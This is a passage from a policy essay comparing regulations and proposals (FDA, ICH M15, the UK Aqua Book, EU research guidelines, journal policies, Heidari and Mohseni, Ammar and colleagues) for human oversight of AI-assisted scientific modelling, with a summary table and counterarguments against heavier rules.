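The FDA's approach is close to the view that measured reliability should determine whether a model can be relied on. Under the draft guidance, a company has to show that the model is credible for its role, but a person does not have to approve each output. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a company seeking drug approval has a strong reason to follow it, because the agency can refuse to rely on a model it finds unconvincing. If that happens, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, or give it a smaller role.

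The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators agree on common standards, applied similar reasoning to mechanistic and statistical models in its M15 guideline, released as a draft in November 2024. The guideline also calls for weighing the model's influence on a decision against the consequences of being wrong, and for companies to plan the analysis before they carry it out. Many of the models it covers describe biological processes, such as how the body absorbs and clears a drug, much as an epidemic model describes how people infect each other.

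The UK government developed its rules in response to a modelling failure. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail franchise after finding mistakes in how officials had calculated the financial guarantees required from bidders. The Treasury then reviewed the models departments relied on, and in 2015 published the Aqua Book, its guidance on producing sound analysis.

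The Aqua Book divides responsibility among the commissioner who needs the analysis, the analyst who does it, and the analytical assurer who makes sure it has been checked properly. The commissioner must explain what the analysis is for and understand its limits well enough to use it. Checking should be proportionate to the stakes and the complexity of the work. A simple, low-risk model may need only documentation and testing by its developer, while one that supports a major decision may need reviewers from outside the department.

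These roles would transfer easily to an agency that uses AI agents. The agent could do much of the analyst's work, but a human analyst would still have to answer the assurer's questions about it. The Aqua Book sets no fine for a department that ignores it. The department's most senior official answers to Parliament for its use of public money, so any penalty for a bad model tends to come after the model has done damage.

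### Research guidelines and journal policies

Most academic modellers work under much looser rules. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (fourth version, 2026) are non-binding and describe their recommendations as "not new requirements". Under the guidelines, researchers remain responsible for what they produce with AI, and their institutions share the accountability. Researchers should also be open about using AI and consider whether it is the right tool for the task.

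The European Commission announced a new version of its guidelines on 16 October. The notice, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), calls it the most comprehensive update so far. The new version adds guidance on agents and more detail on the use of AI in peer review and in judging funding proposals. The previous version, from May, had already strengthened the advice on checking. Humboldt University of Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines* summarises this advice as saying that researchers should verify the sources an AI system cites, its factual claims and its summaries.

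This is sensible advice, but a modeller could follow it and still not notice that the infectious period was wrong. The textbook the agent cited would exist and would give 5 days, but other studies gave 10.

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, said that AI tools cannot be authors, that authors must disclose how they used them, and that humans are responsible for everything they submit. The journal Science went further that year, asking authors for the full prompt and the version of the AI tool.

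Even an agent's full prompt leaves out much of what a reader needs to know about a run. The agent in the Italian vaccination study chose different vaccination rates each time it received the same prompt, so a reader would also need the log and settings from the actual run. Journals can correct or retract a paper when its authors broke the rules, but editors can rarely tell how carefully an author supervised an agent.

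In their paper on authorship, Resnik and colleagues give individual scientists three duties and leave the obligation to monitor, audit and evaluate the AI agents themselves as a topic for future research. No single author could do that well, because patterns in an agent's behaviour show up only across many studies.

### Proposals that would test control directly

Heidari and Mohseni base their approach on what outsiders can check. An examiner can test whether a modeller can explain the model without AI. A rule that she must form her own view of the results before reading the agent's is hard to enforce outside a classroom, because nobody can see whether she followed it.

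Heidari and Mohseni therefore recommend that doctoral programmes ask students to defend their methods aloud, carry out analyses live and criticise work they have not seen before. Criticising unfamiliar work is the closest of these to reviewing models built by AI agents. An epidemiology student might get an unfamiliar model and a chart showing that it fits the data perfectly, then have an hour to identify which assumptions could change the advice based on it.

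Funders would require an AI-use plan, modelled on the data management plans that many already ask for. Applicants would state which stages of the work will use AI and how the team will continue to understand and direct the work. Funders would also treat the time senior scientists spend training junior ones as a legitimate grant cost.

Universities would judge researchers on a few works of their own choosing and on what their former students went on to do, instead of counting papers, which is a poor measure when an agent can write one in an afternoon. For the same reason, Heidari and Mohseni expect that journals will need to limit how many papers each author submits. Some funders already limit grant applications. In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health began accepting no more than six a year from each lead researcher, partly because of AI-written applications.

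Journals would also ask authors to state what people and AI did at each stage, and to separate the references they had read and understood from those they had only consulted. Authors could answer dishonestly, but a reviewer who doubted that an author understood a core reference could ask about it. The editor would know the reviewer's name, so the reviewer would also have to be able to explain their recommendation.

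The examinations are the most convincing of these proposals, because a student can't pass a live analysis by filling in a form. The AI-use plan is the least convincing, because a team could have its agent write it. But most scientists take their last examination near the start of their careers, and the Polish doctors' results suggest that skills can fade within months. Heidari and Mohseni don't address this gap, which regular tests with planted faults would fill. None of the reforms would bind AI companies, which can release results faster than scientists can examine them.

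*Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a roadmap for a field where AI output increasingly informs decisions about wildlife and land. The paper describes AI's arrival in the field as "rapid and largely ungated". The roadmap lists checks and actions under six principles and spreads responsibility among researchers, conservation groups, government agencies, funders, journals and policymakers.

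Two of its recommendations would strengthen control over modelling in general. The first is that when a model will inform management or policy, its developers should set the minimum acceptable performance in advance, ideally with the people who will use the results. The second is that developers should test AI models on data collected after training ended, and that journals, funders and the bodies that commission the work should require such tests rather than rely on authors' promises to test properly.

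The main example is the British Bat Survey. Volunteers put out sound recorders, an AI system identifies the species from the calls, and ecologists check the uncertain identifications. The results contribute to national population trends. The survey sets its software to miss as few bats as possible and relies on experts to remove the false alarms.

The experts are needed because most of the software's detections can be wrong when a species is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 recordings contain a rare species, and that the software detects 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 110 recordings, of which only 9 or 10 would contain the species. An unchecked count would therefore make the species look more than ten times as common as it is. An ecologist could correct this overcount by checking the 110 flagged recordings instead of all 10,000.

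This works because a trained person can often tell the species by looking at a bat call, whereas nobody can tell whether a vaccination projection is right just by looking at it. The survey also uses a single-purpose detector, not an agent that makes modelling choices. Ammar and colleagues present the survey as an illustration, and one of them works for the Bat Conservation Trust, which processes and verifies the recordings, so it isn't an independent test of the roadmap.

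### Who oversees and who checks

The table compares the rules and proposals. The entries for the last two describe what would happen if institutions adopted them.

| Rule or proposal | Who must oversee | What they must be able to do | Who checks | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | People whom the organisation using the system appoints | Understand, override and stop the system | Usually the developer, then national authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
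| US bank guidance (April 2026; excludes AI agents) | Objective, independent experts | Find a model's faults and get it changed | The bank's auditors and its regulators | Nothing for departing from the guidance alone; regulators can act on unsafe practices |
| FDA draft guidance (January 2025) | The drug company, in whatever way it chooses | Show that the model is credible for its role | FDA reviewers | The FDA can refuse to rely on the model |
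| UK Aqua Book (2015) | Commissioner, analyst and assurer | Explain the purpose, do the analysis and confirm that it was checked | The assurer, then the department's senior official | No set penalty; the department answers to Parliament |
| European Commission guidelines (October 2026) | Researchers and their institutions | Verify AI output and answer for it | Nobody under the guidelines themselves | Nothing under the guidelines themselves |
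| Medical journal editors' recommendations (2023) | Authors | Disclose AI use and answer for the paper | Editors and reviewers, mostly on trust | Rejection, correction or retraction |
| Heidari and Mohseni (proposal) | Named researchers and reviewers | Explain and defend the work without AI | Examiners, funders and reviewers | A student could fail; other penalties are up to each institution |
| Ammar and colleagues (proposal) | Experts who interpret AI output | Check doubtful results against standards set in advance | Journals, funders and government agencies | No set penalty |

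The rules that best describe a capable overseer don't yet apply to AI-assisted modelling. Article 14 carries the largest penalties, but it is not yet in effect and will not cover most scientific models. Effective challenge is the most useful standard for a modelling team, but regulators have made it voluntary and excluded AI agents from it. The rules that apply to academic modellers mostly require them to accept responsibility, which an author can do by signing a form. Only Heidari and Mohseni propose directly testing whether people can find mistakes without AI, mainly in doctoral examinations.

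### The case against heavier rules

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly give the EU more time and leave the demands in place. The missed deadlines for standards lend the criticism some weight. Lawmakers wrote the duty before anyone had worked out in detail how to meet it, and companies spent two years preparing for a date that was then postponed.

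The work involved is a serious objection to any rule that treats all models alike. The vaccine protocol took about eleven and a half hours of people's time. A research institute that had to apply it to 1,000 models a year would need nearly seven full-time staff. If it applied the full protocol only to the 50 models that might affect important decisions and spent an hour on each of the others, one person could do the work. Large institutes could comply with the uniform rule more easily than small ones, and it would be hardest on researchers in poorer countries, who already struggle to pay for the AI tools.

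One weakness of sorting models by their stakes is that the people who sort them often benefit from a low rating. Under the bank guidance, each bank decides which of its own models are immaterial. A modeller who wants to publish this month has a similar incentive to call her model exploratory. To guard against this, an outsider would need to check a sample of the ratings, and anyone who used a low-rated model for a higher-stakes decision would have to rate it again.

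In an epidemic that grows at a rate of 0.1 a day, cases quadruple during a two-week review. A law that banned unreviewed models could therefore do more harm than the errors it prevented, particularly if officials then decided without a model. The bank guidance handles this better by allowing urgent use with a warning and tighter limits, much like the shortened version of the vaccine protocol.

Strict rules can also lead researchers to hide their use of AI. Heidari and Mohseni oppose blanket bans partly for this reason, and want researchers to be able to disclose AI use without stigma. If journals treated every paper that disclosed an agent's work as suspect, authors would have a reason not to disclose it, and reviewers would lose the logs they most need.

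Green's objection to oversight policies is that a rule requiring a human reviewer may reassure people about a system the reviewer cannot control. This objection applies much less to rules that require evidence that the review works than to rules that require only a sign-off, however strict. For instance, a ministry could require any team whose model informs a major decision to report how many planted faults its reviewers caught in the past year. A test with 80 faults, at about an hour each, would take about two working weeks of one reviewer's time, plus the time to prepare the faults.
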